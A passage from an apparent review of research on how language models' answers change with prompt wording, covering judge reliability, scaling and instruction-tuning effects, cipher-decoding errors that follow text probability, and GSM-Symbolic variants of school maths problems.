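Hua and colleagues checked whether their judge was lenient enough to hide real failures or erratic enough to create false ones. On ARC-Challenge they repeated the scoring with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got almost the same rank correlation, 0.96 instead of 0.95. The standard deviations in accuracy also agreed closely for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so the judge seems to have produced some of the apparent brittleness. Across the six tests, the main judge agreed well with the students' majority verdict (kappa 0.92). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also had trouble agreeing with each other.

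Judging was easy because the judge was given the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared judges with a reliable algebraic check on MATH problems, using a measure of agreement similar to kappa. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the correct answer.

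This advantage disappears when a question has no single correct answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge with a reference answer was right 88% of the time on a test of correctness. On a test of following precise instructions, it was right 28% of the time, compared with 50% when it used a checklist. The method of Hua and colleagues therefore can't establish how brittle models are when they write essays or give advice.

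Judges can also be brittle. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reworded the instructions to 25 judge models working without reference answers, for example by asking whether a statement was "accurate" instead of "factually correct". They also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself. Beyond that baseline, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judges rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they answered yes or no about facts. The losses were 4.5 points or less when they chose the more relevant passage or the better response, and did not clearly exceed the 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect.

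The yes-or-no result also counts against a strong form of the measurement view. It compares a model's verdicts with each other, not with an answer key, and a simple "yes" or "no" leaves little room for error in rule-based scoring. Claude Opus 4.7, a much more capable model than any that Hua and colleagues tested, gave the same factual verdict 99% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 96% when it was reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgment, so subtle differences in meaning could explain part of the three-point gap. This is a bigger concern for the coherence ratings, since one wording may suggest a stricter standard than another.

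## Scaling and instruction tuning within model families, 2024 to 2026

Developers often release a model in several sizes, and many release each size both as a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned version. Models in such a family share much of their training, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of size or tuning.

Qin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, testing 50 open models from six families. They put multiple-choice questions into five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::" and "A." or "A)". They then measured how the words of each question combined to produce the model's answer, and whether the template changed this.

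### Interactions and their order

An *interaction* is the part of a model's output that depends on a particular set of words appearing together. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" jointly mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure the effect, Qin and colleagues hide words behind a placeholder and record a score *v*, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For two words,

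interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither).

Suppose *v* is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 2 with both visible. The interaction is then 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. The same kind of subtraction works for larger sets of words, and all the interactions add up to the model's score. The *order* of an interaction is the number of words in it, so the interaction between "green" and "hand" has order two.

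A stray colon in the template shouldn't change how the words of the question combine. For each pair of templates, Qin and colleagues took the interactions that were strong under at least one of the two and calculated

difference between the two strengths ÷ average size of the two strengths.

This is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it reverses, for example from favouring the correct answer to opposing it. An interaction that becomes 4.5 times as strong gets about 1.27, and one that becomes 15 times as strong gets 1.75. A model's sensitivity score is the average over all these interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

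The scores ran from 1.268 for Qwen2.5 72B to 1.752 for the base version of Mistral 7B. These are the results for the smallest, a middle and the largest instruction-tuned model in four families, on school science questions:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.691 (7B) | 1.541 (13B) | 1.433 (70B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.684 (0.5B) | 1.565 (7B) | 1.268 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.668 (0.6B) | 1.499 (8B) | 1.406 (32B) |
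| OLMo 2 | 1.739 (1B) | 1.629 (7B) | 1.623 (32B) |

Larger models were less sensitive in all four families, although in OLMo 2 nearly all of the improvement came between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning helped less than size, but it lowered the sensitivity score in 14 of 15 pairs of base and tuned models, by about 0.09 on average.

Newer generations of similar size were not always steadier. Qwen2 7B scored 1.368, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.565, and Qwen3 8B scored 1.499. This fits the earlier finding that small models from 2024 had format gaps about as large as small models from 2023.

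Network design also affected sensitivity. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each word, while a *dense* model uses all its parameters every time. Qin and colleagues compared four pairs of models that used similar numbers of parameters per word, and the mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive in every pair. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 1.580, while the dense 4B model scored about 1.48. The researchers suspect that changing the template sends the question to different subnetworks.

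Larger size, instruction tuning and dense architectures mainly stabilized low-order interactions between words. High-order interactions, which involve more than two-thirds of the words the researchers varied, were the least stable to begin with and improved little.

These scores are high even for the best models. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, and such instability is not brittleness. The score also gives every strong interaction equal weight, so it may include many changes that hardly affect the output. But models with lower scores did tend to give more consistent answers. Unlike a count of flips, the score doesn't depend on how many answers are right, so the ceiling effect can't directly produce the downward trend.

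### Where size and tuning did not help

*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) found that neither greater size nor instruction tuning reliably reduced prompt sensitivity in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It measured how much the probability of a model's reply to one wording changed under another wording. On MMLU, the first-generation OLMo 7B was more sensitive than OLMo 1B. Qin and colleagues also found the 7B more sensitive when they compared the base versions, with scores of 1.699 for 7B and 1.632 for 1B.

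On open-ended requests, the tuned version of Llama 2 7B was more than twice as sensitive to paraphrases as the base model (0.66 compared with 0.25). The way sensitivity was measured may explain part of this difference. If tuning makes a model more confident in one particular reply, rewording the request can change that reply's probability by a larger factor, even if the new reply is just as good.

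Chatterjee and colleagues also trained the base models of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and many prompt templates. Here are the sensitivity scores on MMLU before and after:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.12 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Spelling errors | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
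| Paraphrase | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Training on varied templates greatly reduced sensitivity to templates but gave no protection against typos or paraphrases. This is what the limit view predicts, but it is only modest evidence because sensitivity to typos and paraphrases was already too low to fall much.

The second study, *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used a measure that is easier to interpret. It is the share of questions with one correct answer that flip between two prompts, averaged over all pairs of twelve prompts. Llama 3 70B was the steadiest of the eight models. But Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters flipped about equally often, and some 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from other families did notably well. On the easier tests, the more accurate models generally flipped less, as one would expect from the ceiling effect alone.

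All three studies found that adding one worked example to the prompt usually reduced sensitivity substantially, and that further examples helped less. Chatterjee and colleagues found that one example cut the template sensitivity of the base Mistral 7B from 1.22 to 0.20, but that of its tuned version only from 1.46 to 1.39. An example shows the model what form the answer should take, so much of the sensitivity without one probably comes from uncertainty about the format. Examples don't remove the problem entirely, since the 2023 format search found large gaps between formats even when the prompts contained examples.

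Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 110 billion parameters on common sense and found that they were about equally sensitive when prompts contained no examples. As the researchers added examples, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones. Perhaps size helps little until the prompt makes clear what form the answer should take.

### The worst of eleven phrasings

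*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly models can do when a user chooses an unlucky phrasing, which average scores reveal little about. It used everyday requests, such as sorting email or writing a story. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them, giving eleven phrasings including the original. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's reply with its own reply and estimated the probability that the model's was better. A score of 50% means the two replies were equally good.

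For each request, Cao and colleagues noted the model's best and worst scores among the eleven phrasings. They then averaged these over all requests:

| Model | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% | 13.32 points |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% | 16.25 points |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% | 15.61 points |

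The 70B model's scores on its best and worst phrasings were 45.48 points apart. In one example, a user asks whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. Llama 2 7B answered that it probably was, and scored 99%. When asked instead to "examine the email topic" and decide, it answered that the email did not appear to be spam, and scored 0.05%.

However, the 9.38% comes from taking the worst phrasing of each request separately, not from any single style of prompt. Nobody could pick those phrasings without seeing the replies, and a user who picked at random would average 29.18%. The models themselves were poor at spotting bad phrasings. When Cao and colleagues showed the 70B model the best and worst phrasings of a request, it picked the better one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

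The gap also grows with the number of phrasings, as it did in the format search. For the 70B model, it averaged 16.33 points with two phrasings, 33.60 with five and 45.48 with eleven. Adding the eleventh phrasing still widened the gap by more than a point. Cao and colleagues do not report how much scores vary when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the gap may be due to chance or to an inconsistent judge.

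A model can therefore become much steadier on average and still have a poor worst case. Suppose a model gets a question wrong under 10% of phrasings, and that each phrasing fails independently. The chance that at least one of eleven fails is

1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69%.

If a model's failure rate falls from 10% of phrasings to 5%, its average error halves, but the chance of at least one failure across 11 independent phrasings is still 43%. At a 1% failure rate, that chance is 10%. A company whose customers phrase the same request in thousands of ways would see some of these failures, while an individual user might rarely notice one.

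### Two measures of the same models

This arithmetic doesn't fully reconcile the findings of Cao and colleagues with those of Qin and colleagues. The standard deviation in the table is not a worst-case measure, yet it was no smaller for the 70B model than for the 7B. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up improves performance but not robustness, while Qin and colleagues found a clear decline in sensitivity from 7B to 70B in the same three chat models.

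Part of the explanation is the ceiling effect in reverse. A model that loses almost every comparison has little room to vary, so weak models can look steady. With an average score of *a*, the standard deviation can be at most about

√(*a*(1 − *a*)),

which is 40 points for the 7B model and 45 for the 70B. The observed figures are 34% of this maximum in both cases, and 38% for the 13B model. After this rough correction, sensitivity neither rises nor falls between the smallest and the largest model.

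The type of prompt is unlikely to explain the rest of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues repeated their test with paraphrased and reordered open-ended requests, mostly on Llama 2 models, and again found that larger models were less sensitive. The results more likely differ because Qin and colleagues measured how a model comes to prefer a correct word, while Cao and colleagues scored whole replies. A small difference early in a reply can change everything after it. In the spam example, once Llama 2 had written that the email did not appear to be spam, it then listed reasons for that conclusion.

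### Flips in the largest models of 2024

Llama 2 was no longer close to the frontier by 2024. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues offer some evidence about stronger models in a supplement to their *Nature* paper, "Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable" (2024). There they use "unreliability" to cover three problems: failing easy tasks while solving hard ones, giving wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and prompt sensitivity. They claim that all three persist in OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is weaker than claiming that the problems get worse with size, as the paper's title might suggest.

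The evidence on prompt sensitivity consists of five flips, cases where a change in wording came with a changed answer, with at least one for each model. Zhou and colleagues picked them as examples, so they don't show how often flips happen. They reduced sampling randomness only for Llama and ran the other models in their ordinary chat interfaces, so some of the four flips in those models may be due to chance. The Llama flip, on an addition problem, is better evidence that wording could still change an answer in a model with 405 billion parameters.

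In one of their examples, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned the easier "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the paper's authors, describes a mismatch between how models perform and how difficult people think a task is. To avoid the ceiling effect, brittleness tests therefore need questions that are hard for the model, which may not be the ones that people find hard.

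Wout Schellaert, another co-author, comes close to the limit view. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* quotes him as saying "a fundamental change is needed in the design and development of general-purpose AI". But he is speaking about reliability in general, including people's failure to notice errors. Five hand-picked flips also could not show that brittleness requires such a change.

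### How far the trend can be extended

The decline that Qin and colleagues found fits the fading view, and anyone who holds the limit view has to explain why size helps. But the decline doesn't show that sensitivity will reach zero. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the number of parameters grew 144-fold and the sensitivity score fell by 0.42, or about 0.19 for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the score would reach zero only after more than six further tenfold increases, in a model over a million times larger than the 72B.

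The trend may not continue in a straight line. Qwen2.5's score was still falling between 32 and 72 billion parameters, from 1.430 to 1.268, while OLMo 2's had almost stopped falling by 7 billion. Flips could also disappear before the score reaches zero, because a model can give the same answer even when the interactions behind it change. Finding out how often larger models' answers still flip requires testing those models directly.

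## Ciphers and word reversal: errors that follow the probability of the text, 2023 to 2026

If brittleness comes from the way developers train models, then knowing the training should help to predict which answers will go wrong. A count of flips can't test this, because it shows only how often answers change. McCoy and colleagues started from the training itself. A language model spends most of it learning to predict the next word of Internet text, and they expected this to affect its accuracy in two ways, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant:

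- A model should do better when the correct answer is probable text, such as an ordinary English sentence, than when it is improbable text.
- A model should do better on tasks that turn up often in its training text than on equally simple tasks that turn up rarely.

Ciphers are a good test of both predictions, because a simple rule determines the answer whatever the message happens to be.

### A cipher worked by hand

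A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. People on puzzle forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which they call rot-13. To decode it, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from each, and add 26 if the result is below 1. Here are two words decoded this way:

| Coded word | Positions in the alphabet | After subtracting 13 | Decoded word |
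|---|---|---|---|
| bja | 2, 10, 1 | 15, 23, 14 | own |
| bjy | 2, 10, 25 | 15, 23, 12 | owl |

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a coded version of the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and it decoded the last word as "own". Both words are decoded by the same steps, so anyone who can decode one can decode the other, but "own" is a more likely end to the sentence.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. For each possible answer,

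P(answer, given the code) is proportional to P(code, given the answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the code. The second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If a program applies the cipher exactly, the first factor is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly from examples gives near misses some probability. Suppose it treats "owl" as a 20 times better fit for "bjy" than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence. Then "own" is 50 times more probable overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

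By the same arithmetic, if better training taught the model the cipher so well that "owl" fit a million times better than the more probable word, the correct answer would be 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one. The bias towards probable text would still exist, but it would rarely change an answer. So the argument predicts which errors are likely to remain but doesn't set a minimum number of them.

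### GPT-4's errors in 2023

To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled most of the words to get improbable sequences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are GPT-4's scores on the original sentences and the shuffled ones:

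| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The model always output the most likely next word, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

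In a more precise test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each probable sentence with a similar but unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the probable sentence more often than the correct one. For instance, GPT-4 changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about the need to collaborate with them, and "very beige responsibility" to "very big responsibility". The measurement view cannot explain these errors, because "others" is wrong even under lenient scoring.

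Bayes' rule also suggests that a model that hardly knows a cipher should produce the most probable text, because every answer then fits the code about equally well. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of Hamlet's speech.

The second prediction, about common and rare tasks, also held. The most common cipher shifts in a large sample of web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because a shift of 2 lies between the other two. GPT-4 was also much better at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words (76%) than from the second letters (3%).

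Sorting served as a control. In the same web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. Ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so reversing an order isn't always hard for the model.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer significantly affected accuracy in nearly every combination of model and task. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

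### From improbable answers to reworded prompts

These errors are not prompt brittleness as defined here. A typo or a paraphrase changes the input but not the correct answer or its probability. The "own" and "owl" messages have different correct answers, so a model that gets one right and the other wrong has not flipped its answer.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model might handle unusual input less accurately, because it has seen less of it, but that this would matter less than the probability of the answer, and their results agreed. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones. The probability of the input had no significant effect on its accuracy in reversing words, encoding Pig Latin or forming acronyms. It mattered a great deal for birthdays, where GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most-mentioned public figures and 23%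 of the least-mentioned, but nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have seen the fact before.

Their evidence on wording itself is mixed. The earlier example, multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better when the prompt called the task a temperature conversion. They used only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of 10, to make it less likely that the models had memorized the answers. The theory explains this result well, since the formula mostly appears in training text about temperatures. But it doesn't explain why an uninformative opening sentence also helped. The theory predicts that wording will matter, but often not which wording will work better.

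The argument is still the best one for the limit view, because it predicted the direction of the errors and, in the "owl" test, the wrong word itself. The fading view implies fewer errors over time but gives little indication of which ones will remain. The argument bears on brittleness because unusual wording can make a model less certain what the prompt calls for, and a less certain model relies more on what is probable. If so, rewording should do most harm when the correct answer is unlikely. Altered school mathematics problems come closer to testing this, because a small change can make the familiar answer wrong.

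The argument may not be specific to current training methods. The journal version acknowledges that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. Replacing next-word prediction with another way of learning from text might therefore not help.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out intermediate steps can decode a message one letter at a time, so it should need to guess less. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The models had to decode seven-letter strings with all 25 shifts. The strings ranged in probability from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

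Without intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. If errors on the seven letters of each word were independent, GPT-4 would have gotten about 5% of letters wrong at 70% accuracy and about 17% wrong at 26%. A moderate bias on each letter can therefore produce a large gap in whole-word accuracy.

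GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used sequences of numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of memory and "noisy reasoning", in which each step has some chance of going wrong. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, as expected if more counting meant more mistakes. It rose again for shifts from 20 to 25, apparently because the model took the shorter way round the alphabet. It also jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting but is the most common shift online.

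This supports a middle position between the view that brittleness is a fundamental limit and the view that it is fading. The steps were real reasoning and raised accuracy a lot, but the probability of the text still influenced each one.

### The test on o1-preview

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was a stronger test because it was a reasoning model, whereas the earlier models wrote steps only because the prompt told them to. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by the same team as the original paper, tested it on some of the same tasks.

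On rot-13 messages, o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between probable and improbable answers remained:

| Model | Improbable answers | Probable answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 13% | 51% | 38 points |
| o1-preview (2024) | 47% | 92% | 45 points |

With about 100 messages of each kind, the difference between gaps of 38 and 45 points could easily be chance, and GPT-4's low scores may have limited how large its gap could be. Still, these results don't suggest that the effect shrank. Measured by the ratio of error rates, it grew, since o1-preview failed 6.6 times as often on improbable messages as on probable ones, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4. Accuracy on improbable messages did improve, with o1-preview decoding nearly half of them and GPT-4 about one in eight.

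The effect of task frequency changed much more. On five pairs of tasks, each with one common and one rare task, o1-preview scored about equally well on both. It formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3% on the same two tasks.

McCoy and colleagues saw that this might be a ceiling effect. They therefore made two of the pairs harder while keeping the contrast between common and rare:

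- *Sorting.* Every word in the list now began with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. This lowered accuracy enough for a difference to show, and o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.
- *Ciphers.* The test compared a shift of 13 with the much rarer shift of 12, using messages of different probability. The two shifts came out about equal on probable messages, but o1-preview did better with 13 on the less probable ones.

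They also counted *thinking tokens*, the words and word fragments o1-preview produced in its hidden reasoning before it answered. These counts can differ even when accuracy is at its ceiling, because a model can use more tokens on one question than another and still get both right. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite almost identical accuracy. Ciphers showed the same pattern, but the counts were nearly equal for the other three pairs of tasks.

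The harder versions are a sound response to the ceiling effect, but McCoy and colleagues introduced them after the easier versions had shown almost no difference, and they report them for only two of the five pairs. The comparison of 12 with 13 also has a confound. Thirteen is half the alphabet, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with a shift of 13 but not with a shift of 12. Some of the advantage of rot-13 may come from this symmetry rather than from how common it is, although symmetry can't explain why GPT-4 had done so much better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 2.

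Reasoning training seems to have helped much more with unfamiliar tasks than with unlikely answers. On acronyms, a gap of more than 70 points between common and rare tasks disappeared within about a year, which supports the fading view. But the gap between probable and improbable answers stayed about as wide, and the difference between common and rare tasks returned once the questions were hard enough, which supports the limit view.

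McCoy and colleagues consider the results consistent with their theory. They expected o1-preview to improve because its developers had optimised it for reasoning, and to still make more errors on improbable text because it had probably also learned next-word prediction. This is plausible, but because the theory allows for both outcomes, either one supports it less. It would be clearer evidence against the theory if a later model still made many errors on hard ciphers but made them equally often on probable and improbable messages.

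### After o1-preview

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The o1-preview scores, now two years old, show what one round of reasoning training did in 2024, but not how large the effect is in current models.

The closest follow-up, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), tested shift ciphers on English words and on nonsense words. In December 2024, GPT-4o decoded all of the English messages with a shift of 3, but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English messages and 32% of the nonsense ones. Each percentage is based on only 25 messages.

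QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense messages correctly, partly because it often hit the length limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a second reasoning model, received only one nonsense message because its server was unstable in February 2025, and it decoded that message correctly. When asked to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, it failed in all five attempts, each time getting one letter wrong or swapping two neighbouring ones.

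The written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 is more informative than their scores. It repeatedly expressed doubt about correct decodings because the result was not English. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that o1-preview might favour lines of reasoning that led to plausible answers, but OpenAI kept that model's reasoning hidden. Such doubt is usually sensible, since people rarely encode nonsense. It would help a model catch real mistakes, and it does harm only when the improbable answer is correct.

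*CipherBank* (2025) found that models often got names wrong when decoding two more complicated ciphers. This fits the theory that errors follow the probability of the text, since names are hard to guess from context, but those ciphers are difficult for many other reasons too. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings and asks which shift produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so a consistent preference must come from the model. The method could measure a model's bias directly, but the models tested are not reasoning models.

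A new test would need questions that current models still get wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tasks with a single correct output, such as replacing letters, and found that accuracy dropped sharply once the output passed a certain length. The study did not vary the probability of the text, but longer messages could lower accuracy enough to show whether errors still lean towards ordinary English. Such a test would not show whether reasoning also limits the damage from typos. Testing that requires changing the prompt.

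### Models that run code

McCoy and colleagues suggest that one solution may be to give a model a component that doesn't rely on probability, such as one that runs Python code. A program that shifts each letter back 13 places will always turn "bjy" into "owl".

Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and then to give the answer itself, without running the code. Its answers were often wrong, but when the researchers ran the functions, every one produced the correct output, for both English and nonsense and for every shift. So even a 2024 model could have avoided the effect on this task by running its own code.

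Using code to decode a message does not prevent every error. The model still has to recognise that the task calls for code, copy the coded message into the program accurately, and report the result unchanged. Copying and reporting both require the model to write improbable text. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it, and a model could "correct" an improbable word in the message in the same way. Software can avoid some of these errors by passing the message directly to the program and showing the user the program's output.

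Code also helps only with tasks that can be stated as an exact procedure. It can decode ciphers, reverse lists and multiply numbers, but no short program can decide whether a passage contains a stereotype or an email is spam. On those tasks the model has to produce the answer itself, and a change of wording can still affect it. Wording may also affect whether the model uses code at all. Code may solve the problem for a user with a cipher, even if the model is as biased towards probable text as before.

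## Changed names, numbers and added clauses in mathematics problems, 2024 to 2026

School mathematics problems are easy to change while keeping the steps of the solution the same. A model that works out the answer should do equally well whether the question is about 30 apples or 40 pears, but one that has memorised the question, or that matches new questions to familiar ones, may give a familiar answer that is now wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of school problems from GSM8K, which need only the four basic operations.

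### Templates and variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. Each template has conditions that keep the question sensible, for example that the answer must be a whole number. Here is a template in shortened form, with one variant from the dataset and one invented for illustration:

- *Template:* [Name] has [x] building blocks, [y] stuffed animals and [z] stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to [t] toys. How many balls were in the tube?
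- *From the dataset:* Valeria has 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 238 toys. How many balls were in the tube? (Answer: 90)
- *Invented:* Priya has 24 building blocks, 65 stuffed animals and 12 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 160 toys. How many balls were in the tube? (Answer: 59)

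The solution is always *t* − *x* − *y* − *z*. Mirzadeh and colleagues had 50 variants of each template, which gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Every prompt contained eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step.

Some variants also added one or two clauses that the solution had to take into account, such as a discount on a phone bill. Others added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

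Only some of these changes can reveal prompt brittleness. A new name leaves the correct answer as it was, and so does an irrelevant clause. New numbers change the answer, so they test whether a model can repeat the same steps, and a further step simply makes the problem harder. These are the scores of five models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | Irrelevant clause |
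|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that new names and numbers lowered the performance of all models, but their results include exceptions. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, while o1-mini and two versions of Llama 3 8B scored higher on the variants, with gains ranging from slight to large. Most of the small open models lost several points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

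### The irrelevant clause

Adding an irrelevant clause caused far more errors than changing names or numbers. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

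Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many similar questions in which such a phrase did call for a subtraction. This resembles the "owl" error in the cipher tests, where GPT-4 produced something more familiar than the right answer. A hurried student might make the same mistake, since school problems rarely include a number for no reason. Some of the clauses make the mistake more likely. One question is how much more the sourdough loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the donated items still count.

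The clause was added to questions that already had new names and numbers, so the fair comparison is with the second column of scores. Against that column, o1-preview's score fell by 15 points and it made about three times as many errors. The added length alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because the score of this reasoning model had not dropped when two further clauses were added.

Worked examples didn't solve the problem either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, before asking the version that included it. Several models did no better than before, although some weaker ones improved a lot. When the eight examples were other questions with irrelevant clauses, Llama 3 8B's score didn't change and a Phi-3 model's score fell slightly.

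Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning may be "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning". They define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a new goal, which excludes repeating steps seen before. They also think the problem goes too deep for worked examples or further training to fix easily, which is close to the limit view. But their evidence on further training comes from one small model, Phi-3.5. Training it on questions with one added clause slightly improved its score on such questions but lowered its score on questions with two.

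### What a test of 100 questions can show

The drops for new names and numbers were mostly small, and a test of 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has a true accuracy of *a*, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*),

which is 3 points for an accuracy of 90% and 100 questions. Such a model would score anywhere from 84% to 96% on about 95 of every 100 tests of this kind. The fall of 3.3 points in o1-preview's score amounts to three or four questions. Its fall of 15 points with the irrelevant clause is much harder to put down to chance.

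Testing 50 variants of each of 100 questions helps less than it seems to, because the 5,000 answers cover only 100 different problems and the score on the original questions is based on one answer to each.

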